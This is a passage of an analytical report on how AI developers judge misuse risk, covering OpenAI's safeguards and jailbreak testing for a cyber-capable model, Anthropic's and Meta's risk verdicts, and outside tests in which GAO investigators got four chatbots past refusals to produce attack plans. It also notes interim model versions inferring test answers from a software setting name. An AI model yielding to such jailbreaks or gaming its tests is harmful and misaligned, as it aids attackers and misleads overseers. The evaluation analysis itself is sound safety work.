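As the expensive stages of an attack become cheap, other stages make up more of its cost. In Irregular's tests of single skills, Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws but 52 per cent in evasion. Avoiding detection might therefore become the main cost of an attack with Astra. AISI's ranges would not measure that cost, because they do not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

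*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes another approach, which is to estimate the total damage from a given kind of attack. Analysts start with attackers who make little or no use of AI. They estimate how many there are, how often each one tries, the chance of completing each stage and the damage from a success. Experts then estimate how a model with a particular benchmark score would change those numbers. A simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' estimates to produce a range for the total risk.

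*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyber attacks, using scores from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. It separates AI's effects on how well attacks work, how many take place and which targets attackers choose. To see why that helps, suppose that 100 groups each try ten attacks a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 7.5 per cent and doubles the number of attempts, the damage triples to $30 million. A benchmark could help analysts estimate the rise in the success rate, but they would have to guess how many more attacks criminals would attempt if costs fell.

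Even the link between benchmarks and success rates is mostly a matter of judgement. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), eleven experts estimated how a model's help would affect the chance of successfully developing and deploying malware, depending on how hard a puzzle the model could solve. Their estimates suggested that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, might raise that chance by 5 to 10 per cent. A rise from 50 to 55 per cent, for example, would cut the cost per success by only 9 per cent. Newer models have since replaced those, so the method is of more interest than the estimate.

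The method also needs benchmarks that models haven't mastered. OpenAI retired the puzzles it had used for its High threshold because its models had nearly reached the maximum score. If two models score close to 100 per cent, a calculation based on that score assigns them the same risk, even if one is much cheaper to use.

METR's sample safety framework is more direct and states a threshold for cyber attacks in terms of cost. Such a threshold could cover large numbers of small attacks, which a rule about hardened critical systems leaves out. To be testable, it would have to specify the attack, the attacker's skills and the baseline year. For example, a developer could set the threshold at a tenth of what it cost a small criminal group to break into a specified network in 2021. The developer would then need to time people working with and without the model, since the computing bill doesn't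 include labour. It would also have to repeat the calculation whenever it cut its prices, because cheaper tokens could push an unchanged model over the threshold.

### When defenders' costs fall too

All these measures concern attackers, but defenders can use the same models. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's argument that securing a system now means spending more on tokens to find its flaws than attackers will spend to exploit them. If so, a cheaper model need not favour attackers, because it also makes the defenders' search cheaper. Sperisen and colleagues similarly warn that tests that measure only attacks omit the help defenders receive.

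OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues for giving approved defenders advanced models before attackers can use similar ones at scale. The argument is strongest for widely used software. Mozilla, for example, can fix a flaw in Firefox once and protect everyone who installs the update, while attackers who don't share their discoveries each have to pay for their own search. The head start helps only if defenders find the important flaws and users install the fixes in time.

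The Firefox results also suggest that even if a defender outspends every attacker this year, its software may still have flaws that next year's model can find. Firefox's developers had already hardened the browser with several generations of advanced models when GPT-6 Cyber found the 81 serious flaws.

The argument is much weaker for an organisation with old equipment and few technical staff. If a search like the one on Zero Energy costs $168, a small firm can afford it as easily as a criminal can, but the criminal can use the result immediately, while the firm has to repair or replace its systems. A model may do little to reduce the cost of that work. Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to GPT-6.2 Astra's results by advising organisations to take old systems offline, which may be slow and expensive for a firm that depends on them.

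Testers could measure how much a model helps both attackers and defenders. They could record the cost per successful attack on a simulated network, give a defender the same model and a fixed budget for repairs, and then attack again. If $5,000 of repairs raised the cost of an attack from $200 to $20,000, the model would have helped the defender a great deal. If the cost rose only to $250, the repairs would deter few attackers. AISI plans simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would make such an experiment more realistic.

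## How do developers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable?

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber attacks, and released the model two days later. It could do both because the threshold concerns inherent risk, before safeguards are applied, while the release depended on residual risk, which remains after them. To justify such a release, a developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that make such arguments. In Samadi's view, the best of them let an outsider follow each step from the measured capability to the decision.

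### How OpenAI released a model at its highest threshold

OpenAI begins its argument by saying that the safeguards must stop malicious people from using the skills that put Astra over the Critical threshold. The card describes three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. Falling costs would probably first bring a wave of cheap break-ins at small firms, which is not among the three.

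OpenAI assesses whole operations as well as single requests, because a user can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several accounts. It also considers harm the model might do without a malicious user, which a separate monitoring system handles.

The first safeguard against misuse is the model's own refusals. With the other safeguards off, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's cyber test, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test favours Astra, since OpenAI built it from attacks on older models. Even so, about one attempt in twelve got past its refusals, which leaves many for the other safeguards to block.

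OpenAI then scans every conversation in two stages. A fast classifier flags those about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model checks whether an answer is dangerous enough to block. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns inside Astra while it writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a second check finishes. An account that keeps triggering these systems may face stricter refusals, lose access to some capabilities or be banned.

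Restricted access matters most for advanced cyber work, where approved defenders can use a more permissive configuration called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI tested how often Astra would write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that an attacker could use a flaw. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, so much of the protection for this kind of work comes from checking who the user is. A criminal who took over an approved account would get the same help as a defender until OpenAI noticed. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. Daybreak Blue doesn't remove every limit, since Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a wider set of advanced cyber requests.

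OpenAI also attacked Astra and its safeguards together. Its testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which customers cannot see. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. Searches for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which include how much the jailbreak unlocks and how much it weakens the model.

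These are the most relevant results in the card, because an attacker faces all the safeguards at once. OpenAI searched hard for jailbreaks, using an estimated 200,000 hours of GPU time on one part of the automated testing. But OpenAI does not say how many new jailbreaks it found, and it accepts that some universal ones probably exist for any model of this type. It claims that finding one would take an attacker considerable time and effort.

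OpenAI made the final decision in private. Its Safety Advisory Group received an internal Safeguards Report, longer than the public summary, and made a recommendation. The company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI publicly concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The published evidence supports a more modest claim, that Astra's cyber skills are much harder to misuse with the safeguards than without them. It does not include the decision rule that Samadi's test requires, because it does not specify what result would have led OpenAI to delay the release again.

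### How much two layers stop together

Developers often defend their safeguards by pointing out that there are several of them. Having several helps less if they fail on the same requests.

Suppose that a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and a classifier blocks 90 per cent of them. If their failures are independent, the classifier catches nine-tenths of what the model lets through, and only 1 per cent of requests get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they fail on exactly the same requests, the classifier adds nothing and 10 per cent get through. In general, when both layers miss a share *p* of requests and their failures have a correlation of *r*:

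**share that gets through both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)**

If *p* is 0.1, a correlation of 0.1 raises the share from 1 to 1.9 per cent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5 per cent.

The layers' failures are likely to be somewhat correlated because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose nine in ten requests are obvious and each layer misses 2 per cent of them, while the rest are well disguised and each layer misses 82 per cent. Each layer still stops 90 per cent overall. But even if the two layers fail independently within each group, about 6.8 per cent of requests get through both, nearly all of them disguised. A developer should worry most about the people who take the trouble to disguise a request.

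OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. This is sensible, since two systems trained on the same examples would tend to share blind spots. But separate training can't remove the correlation that arises because some requests are harder for both systems to catch. Developers can measure how much correlation remains by testing the second layer only on requests that get past the first, or by testing both layers together.

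The Astra card includes a combined test for biology, in which SecureBio sent requests to a version of Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that a model ought to refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. OpenAI also reports how the two stages of its monitor perform together, but that result leaves out the model's refusals. For cyber attacks, the combined evidence comes from searches for jailbreaks, which produce findings rather than a rate. Meta tests its finished product with the system-level safeguards on, so its refusal scores are also combined results, but they don't show how much each layer contributes.

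SecureBio's figure means that about one in six of the requests it thought should be refused got a substantive answer. OpenAI could reasonably reply that SecureBio used a different standard for what to refuse, and that some of those answers may be nearly harmless. More generally, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help, tailored to their problems, at many steps.

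As a rough calculation, suppose an attacker needs useful answers to ten questions, and each attempt has an independent 17.1 per cent chance of success. He would get all ten answers less than 1 per cent of the time with five attempts per question, and about 54 per cent of the time with fifteen. OpenAI's case therefore depends heavily on noticing him between his 50th and 150th requests, but the company says in the card only that its thresholds for acting against accounts vary by product and will change.

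The argument also depends on how much help he needs. If two answers were enough, five attempts at each would get him both 37 per cent of the time. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from text. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One determined amateur is weak evidence about amateurs in general, and making explosives is different from making viruses. But threat models are about rare people, so an assessment based on a typical novice may miss someone like him.

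### Anthropic's thresholds and changing verdicts

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, CB-2 also concerns more capable attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, and potentially far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 caused.

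Anthropic argues differently for each of the two thresholds. It treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, so its verdict on known weapons depends on safeguards. For Mythos Preview, these included real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic called the remaining risk "very low but not negligible", but a broken classifier would undermine that verdict. For novel weapons, it relies mainly on the finding that its models fall short of CB-2, so a capability test that missed something would undermine its verdict there.

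Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering all its models, including some it has not released. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in the report that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, because nobody had switched them on.

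The number of conversations measures exposure, not misuse. The expected harm could be close to zero if no contractor wanted a weapon. But a layer that Anthropic was counting on stopped nothing in that traffic. In the example of two independent layers, losing one raises the share of harmful requests that get through from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

A post on a personal security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the effect as a retroactive downgrade of the verdict on known weapons. Of the four risk categories it counts in the report, known weapons and misalignment got worse, though neither rose above "low". Misalignment went from "very low" to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for that change. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as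 Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) gives the verdict as "low" for both known and novel weapons, with CB-2 still not met.

Anthropic's system cards often assess a new model by comparing it with the company's most capable one. In May, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the capabilities of its strongest model. This approach saves work and is reasonable when the new model is weaker, but any error in assessing the strongest model carries over to the others. In the newest card, the finding that the model falls short of CB-2 applies to both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, since they are the same model. Their residual risk may differ, because it depends on the safeguards and on who has access.

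The public can't see all of the evidence. The contents page of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, lists an appendix whose title and text are both redacted. In a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it removed text if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The first reason is strong, but the second requires Anthropic to weigh its own commercial interests against the public's, and readers can't tell which reason applied to a given redaction. Anthropic's technical staff and some outside reviewers can see the full text.

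METR, one of those reviewers, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, and that kind of evidence does not exist on the day a model comes out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was more critical, and found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" verdict on automated research. METR (2026) also had non-public material for this review. Neither review covers chemical and biological weapons, so they show what outside scrutiny can achieve but do not confirm Anthropic's verdicts on misuse.

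### How Meta reaches "moderate or lower"

Meta's June 2026 report covers Muse Spark Contemplating, a version of its Muse Spark model that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. Meta considers a deployment high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to any of the threat scenarios in its framework. It ran biology and chemistry tests and left refusals out of the scores. The new version did better than Muse Spark on troubleshooting virology experiments (51.9 per cent against 49.7) and on practical knowledge of dangerous pathogens (60.9 against 55.7), but slightly worse on molecular biology. Meta had already concluded that it could not rule out high risk for Muse Spark without safeguards, and it concluded the same for the new version.

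Meta then applied the safeguards it had already designed for Muse Spark. These refuse dangerous requests, detect people who keep trying, and look for worrying patterns in a user's behaviour over time. Meta checked that the refusals still worked, and concluded that they reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". It doesn't describe all the safeguards, saying that this would weaken them.

On SecureBio's test of biological requests, Muse Spark refused 98.0 per cent and the new version 95.4 per cent, so the failure rate more than doubled, from 2.0 to 4.6 per cent. Some of this may be chance, and refusals of requests about chemical agents improved slightly, to 99.8 per cent. Meta wrote that its safeguards "continue to perform robustly" and kept its verdict of "moderate or lower". That verdict covers such a wide range that the risk could double without changing the verdict.

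Meta argued differently for cyber attacks, because it had not found high risk there even before safeguards. The new version is available only as a chat service inside Meta AI, without the tools a model would need to run an attack by itself. Meta had already tested Muse Spark with such tools and found that it did not reach high risk. It assumed that the new version's hacking skills were about the same, and did not repeat those tests.

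This is a good argument for a chat service, but it would not apply if the same model were released to software developers or as a download. Meta limits its conclusion to deployment within Meta AI. It also postpones the full assessment of one group of chemical and biological outcomes until a future release makes it necessary, though it says the model may show similar risks for those outcomes.

Samadi praises Meta for separating the risk before safeguards from the risk after them. But once a developer has conceded that the model may be high risk without safeguards, whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends entirely on the safeguards, and Meta says least about those.

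### What the verdicts mean

The wording is easy to misread because the phrases look like points on a single scale.

| Wording | Who used it, and about what | Before or after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" | OpenAI, August 2026: critical cyber capability; Meta, June 2026: high chemical and biological risk | Before |
| "Sufficiently minimize" | OpenAI, September 2026: severe harm from Astra | After |
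| "Very low but not negligible" | Anthropic, on Mythos Preview: known chemical and biological weapons | After |
| "Low" | Anthropic, August 2026: chemical and biological weapons | After |
| "Moderate or lower" | Meta, June 2026: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control | After |

None of these verdicts includes a probability. Some are based on an amount of harm, such as the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm or the comparison with COVID-19 in Anthropic's definition of CB-2. Those definitions show which disasters the developers are trying to prevent, but not how likely a disaster can be before they stop calling the risk low.

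If an attack would kill 10,000 people, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it each year means 10 expected deaths a year, and a one-in-twenty chance means 500. One careful person might call a one-in-twenty risk low because the attack probably won't happen in a given year, while another would find it intolerable.

One company's risk ratings can at least be put in order. Anthropic rated misalignment risk "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6, "very low, but higher than for previous models" in its update on Mythos Preview, and then "low" in August. Its estimate rose, but the ratings don't show by how much. Ratings from different companies can't even be put in order. Meta's "moderate or lower" includes low risk, so it isn't necessarily worse than Anthropic's "low", and neither company has said how its scale corresponds to the other's.

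"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence, and could be true of a model with a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous or one with a 60 per cent chance. Developers use the phrase to justify precautions before they are sure the precautions are needed. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections although it had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Samadi considers this good practice because the uncertainty changed what Anthropic did. The phrase becomes less informative as models approach full marks on the tests, because developers can't use a test that every new model passes to rule out danger.

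Developers have a fair reason for avoiding numbers. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate, so a figure such as 0.3 per cent would suggest knowledge that no one has. A wide range would avoid this problem and let outsiders check whether a company that moves from "very low" to "low" thinks the risk has risen by half or tenfold.

### Judging their own work

A developer that decides whether its own product is safe enough has a conflict of interest, and METR's review of the research verdict shows that this is a practical concern.

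Developers reply partly by bringing in outsiders, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, Irregular and the four testing companies. Anthropic (2026) concedes part of the objection in its June 2026 policy framework, writing that transparency "alone is not sufficient" for advanced AI, but that it gives governments, evaluators and the public a record of how a developer manages risk. Anthropic wants developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, along with system cards and a safety framework.

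The August report is the best evidence for that reply, because Anthropic used it to disclose an embarrassing mistake. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says he used to be sceptical of such reports but now thinks Anthropic reveals a lot it did not have to, "some of it rather alarming", provided it is not silently leaving out the worst. That is hard to check from outside. Anthropic took eleven months to fix the gap in its classifiers, and readers of its earlier cards could not have discovered it.

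### Changing the thresholds

A developer can also change the standard by which it judges a model. Some changes are clearly justified, such as dropping a test that leaks information the model isn't supposed to have. To test whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI introduced three new tests and retired two old ones. In one of the retired tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without knowing how many there were. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from the name of a setting in the test software.

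The replacements still leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60. On another, its best version scored 0.45 against a cut-off of 0.75. OpenAI chose these cut-offs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, calls them preliminary, and expects to change them. Slightly different cut-offs would not have changed the result on either test, but Astra came closer on an older test that OpenAI kept, scoring 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. If a future model scores 0.61 on that test, OpenAI's response will show how firm the cut-off is. Changing a cut-off after a model has crossed it would be more suspect than changing it beforehand.

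Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In the older policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans and on the Risk Reports.

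Anthropic's new policy gives the public more information but drops the commitment to stop if safeguards are found inadequate. The company's response to such a finding now depends partly on how far ahead it is. The added information is valuable, as the August report shows, but it does not restrain the company in the way the old pledge did.

### When competitors enter the decision

Developers have a serious argument for taking competitors into account. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, users will move to models with weaker safeguards, and the careful developer will have less money for safety research and less influence over the rules. A pause by one company might therefore weaken that company without protecting anyone.

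In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it too might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

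These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them. The reasoning also fails when several companies use it at once. Suppose two similar models would each cause nine injuries a year if only one were available, and ten in total if both were. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds only one injury a year, given that the other model is already available, but together these statements account for only two of the ten injuries.

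A pause by either company alone would prevent one injury, while a pause by both would prevent all ten. This supports the developers' claim that stopping alone achieves little, but it equally supports an agreement or law that binds them both. A company that lets its competitors' conduct affect its decision should also tell readers whether its verdict means that the model is low risk or that the model adds little to the risk others have already created.

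## Do independent tests of attack planning agree with the system cards?

Outside testers have found that chatbots help plan attacks more readily than the refusal scores in system cards suggest. The best-known test comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

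### The GAO test

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI, and its investigators ran the tests in spring 2026 without telling the developers. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), they used survey and web traffic data to pick four widely used platforms. They randomly assigned two to tests of planning a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device, and the other two to tests of planning an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, the consumer models of the time.

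The tests set off safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators got past them with techniques that GAO describes as common, and obtained a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO sensibly withheld its prompts and did not say which chatbot produced which plan, but this makes the test hard for others to repeat. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

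GAO checked the plans by doing its own research, visiting sites and consulting experts. Kevin Walsh, its director of IT and cybersecurity audits, says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander confirmed the explosives would detonate. Experts also confirmed that the attacks on the grid would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO judged the plans "largely viable" overall, and that the investigators changed some checks for safety and did not test every instruction.

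These checks are good evidence that much of the information was accurate, but weaker evidence that a beginner could have used it, because a beginner may fail to build a design that an expert judges would work. GAO says the information could assist planning, but doesn't claim that an attack would have succeeded. The investigators also combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, so 12 hours is an upper limit for professional investigators. A beginner might have needed longer or missed the mistakes.

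### What four successes in four trials support

If every team like GAO's that spends up to 12 hours with a popular chatbot has the same chance of producing a usable plan, four successes in four trials give a 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance of about 40 to 100 per cent. The lower limit is the success rate at which four successes in a row would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time (0.40⁴ ≈ 0.025). A true rate of 10 or 20 per cent is therefore very unlikely. But the result is consistent both with safeguards that always fail against such a team and with safeguards that hold slightly more often than not. Forty successes in forty trials would have raised the lower limit to 91 per cent.

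Narrower claims have less support. GAO had two successes in two trials of the explosives scenario, which puts the lower limit on the success rate at about 16 per cent. For any single chatbot, it had one success in one trial, and the lower limit is 2.5 per cent. According to MeriTalk, GAO acknowledges that it ran too few trials for statistical significance and that the results do not support comparisons between platforms.

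Even the 40 per cent is only a rough guide, because the trials were not random. GAO chose widely used chatbots, its experts helped choose the attacks, and its investigators could apply what they learned from one chatbot to the next. Four successes that depend on each other give less information than four independent ones, so a fair interval would be wider, though nobody can calculate by how much.

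A single success is still enough to show that a chatbot's safeguards can fail against a persistent user.

### The companies' replies

Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary web searches and so had not measured uplift. According to IBTimes UK, GAO agreed that such a comparison would have value, but replied that it had not set out to measure whether chatbots make planning faster.

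Anthropic is right about this, and GAO's reply fits badly with its own summary. In the summary, GAO writes that the information was not new, but that the platforms could turn it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Supporting that claim about speed requires a comparison that GAO did not make, such as giving a second team the same 12 hours and only a search engine. If that team had also produced usable plans, the chatbots would have added little.

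The missing comparison matters less for judging the safeguards. The chatbots refused some of the requests before supplying the information, so their developers presumably did not want them to supply it. The safeguards therefore failed by the developers' own standards, even if the investigators could have found everything in a library.

OpenAI argued that GAO did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed to the plans from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. That may well be true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because such information could be anything from a street map to a weapon design. The more of a plan the investigators supplied, the less it shows about how much a chatbot would help someone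 without their experience.

All four companies also said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI offered some evidence by giving GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses. Astra generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. OpenAI had judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and it said Astra refused the requests behind all three, according to FedScoop.

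The replay suggests that Astra is safer than the model GAO tested, but it was an easy test because the investigators had written those requests while talking to an older model. If Astra had refused them in a live test, the investigators would have tried something else. OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks gave Astra the same advantage. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and GAO did not verify the result.

SpaceXAI, which now operates Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently according to risk, and that it considers the paid American accounts GAO used less risky than free or foreign ones. This may explain part of Grok's result, but it is not very reassuring, since an American attacker can also pay for a subscription.

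The companies' monitoring did little to stop the investigators. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Developers count on monitoring to catch people whom refusals do not deter. A late suspension might still help prevent an attack if the company also alerted the police, but the user would already have the information.

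### A benchmark for terrorism

GAO examined four sets of answers closely, while Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, put a large number of questions to many models. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) makes the case for the non-profit's benchmark and describes what models will provide to terrorists as "almost entirely unmeasured". This is an exaggeration, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all publish results of refusal tests covering violence or extremism. The article's complaint that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, is better founded.

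Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot on 1 July 2026. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* reports that about a third of the responses from 27 models gave a would-be attacker usable help. The testers sent almost 2,500 simple questions, or about 90 per model if divided equally. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that some models fully refused almost 90 per cent of requests, while one leading product refused fewer than half. The testers also identified "hedged compliance", in which a response opens with a refusal or a warning and then supplies everything the user asked for. In one set of results, 57 per cent of responses were refusals and another 15 per cent were hedged compliance, so a careless grader could count both as refusals and report a rate of 72 per cent.

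The testers judged each answer against what they thought a person could ordinarily find by searching the web. This is better than ignoring the baseline, but a comparison with people who actually searched would be more convincing.

The full report followed on 9 October and covered 162 models and 627 questions. A model fails if it gives "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scores below 90 out of 100, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The score measures how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on more dangerous subjects.

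Tech Against Terrorism ranked 134 of the models. Entrevue's *Terrorism* (2026) reports that 81 gave at least one complete answer that the testers considered particularly dangerous, another 51 gave some useful information, and two provisionally passed. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that both came from Anthropic. Open-weight models can be altered so that they no longer refuse, and all 13 altered models in the test failed.

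The pass rule is strict. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 but was not one of the two that passed. Suppose 300 of the 627 questions concerned mass-casualty subjects, and a model gave a complete answer to one such question in a thousand. It would have about a 26 per cent chance of failing (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), although a developer would report its score as 0.999. With 3,000 such questions, its chance of failing would be about 95 per cent. A rule based on the worst answer makes sense if one answer could contribute to many deaths. But the share of models that fail depends partly on how many questions the testers ask, so "three in five failed" does not mean three in five usually help terrorists.

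The average for leading commercial models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is a better guide to typical behaviour. On average, these models gave usable answers in 1.9 per cent of cases when the user declared a terrorist purpose, and in 16.9 per cent when the user claimed to be a security researcher. If the testers asked all 627 questions both ways, that is about 12 usable answers for the declared terrorist and 106 for the supposed researcher.

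LBC reports that 24 models gave a complete answer to a user who said plainly that he was a terrorist and intended mass harm. The pilot's figure of about a third is not comparable with these averages because the two editions covered different models, so the lower figures in October are not evidence that models improved over the summer.

Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its benchmark records only whether a model gives the requested help, not whether anyone could use it, according to CBS News. A model could therefore fail the benchmark by giving instructions that don't work. GAO had experts check whether its plans would work, but they checked only four. Neither test compared people using a chatbot with people using only a search engine, so neither measured uplift.

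The companies also had much less opportunity to challenge the benchmark than to challenge GAO's report, which included their letters. Tech Against Terrorism sent them its findings on 8 October, the day before publication, so any errors in its grading may not have been found yet.

### Why both sets of results can be true

The outside tests show that a high refusal score is a poor guide to what a determined person can get from a model, partly because that person can keep asking. The tests are not evidence that any developer published a false score.

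FedScoop reports that one company told GAO its model had given harmless answers to roughly a third of more than 300 GAO prompts, refused another third and redirected the rest towards something less harmful. By that account, nearly all the responses looked safe. OpenAI's figures are similar. If the three responses it criticised were the only failures among the 325, the safe completion rate was 99.1 per cent, better than the 95.9 per cent that OpenAI reported in August for GPT-5.6 Sol in difficult conversations about violence.

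A rate like this gives little protection over hundreds of requests. If failures are independent, a chatbot that answers safely 99 per cent of the time will fail at least once in about 95 per cent of 300-request sessions. At 99.8 per cent, it will fail in about 45 per cent, still above the lower limit of GAO's interval. These figures overstate the chance of getting a plan, because one unsafe answer would rarely amount to one. However, investigators who learn from refusals would succeed more often.

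Persistence can't explain Tech Against Terrorism's results, because its pilot used single questions. Its October test suggests that framing matters more, since leading models gave usable answers 1.9 per cent of the time to a declared terrorist and 16.9 per cent of the time to someone claiming to be a researcher. xAI's nearly perfect score on explicit requests resembles the first result. An attacker who lies about his purpose is closer to the second.

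Tech Against Terrorism believes that models respond to a user's stated purpose rather than to the request itself. Its founder, Adam Hadley, says that a model that refuses a self-declared terrorist but answers someone claiming to be a researcher has only learned to be "polite", according to UA.News' *Test finds dangerous responses in 132 of 134 AI models*. OpenAI, by contrast, considers some differences of this kind correct. It told GAO that its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, "even if the same information would be appropriate in another context".

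Both positions are reasonable for different questions. Security staff, journalists and historians need to know how past attacks happened, and a model that ignored their purpose would turn many of them away. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, and a chatbot can't check. The claim should therefore count for very little when someone asks for instructions that could directly help kill many people. A developer that wants to serve the few researchers who need such material can verify their identities, as OpenAI does before giving cyber defenders more permissive access.

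Some of the difference between the outside tests and the cards comes from the age of the models. GAO ran its tests in spring, but by the time it published, several of the current cards described models released between September and November. Safety can change that quickly, as it did with OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, so GAO's result is weak evidence about how the newer models behave. But companies can't assume that each new model is safer than the last, since OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had declined in GPT-6.2 Astra. Only a new covert test could show whether GAO's investigators would still succeed.

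Testers also disagree about what counts as harmful. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight of ten chatbots helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. The prompts even contained hints of a motive, such as racist remarks. Meta AI helped in 97 per cent of responses, while Claude refused more than half the time and discouraged the user in 76 per cent. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, the rate for leading models was far lower, at 1.9 per cent. Hints are easier to miss than an open declaration, but the two groups probably also asked for different things and judged the answers by different standards.

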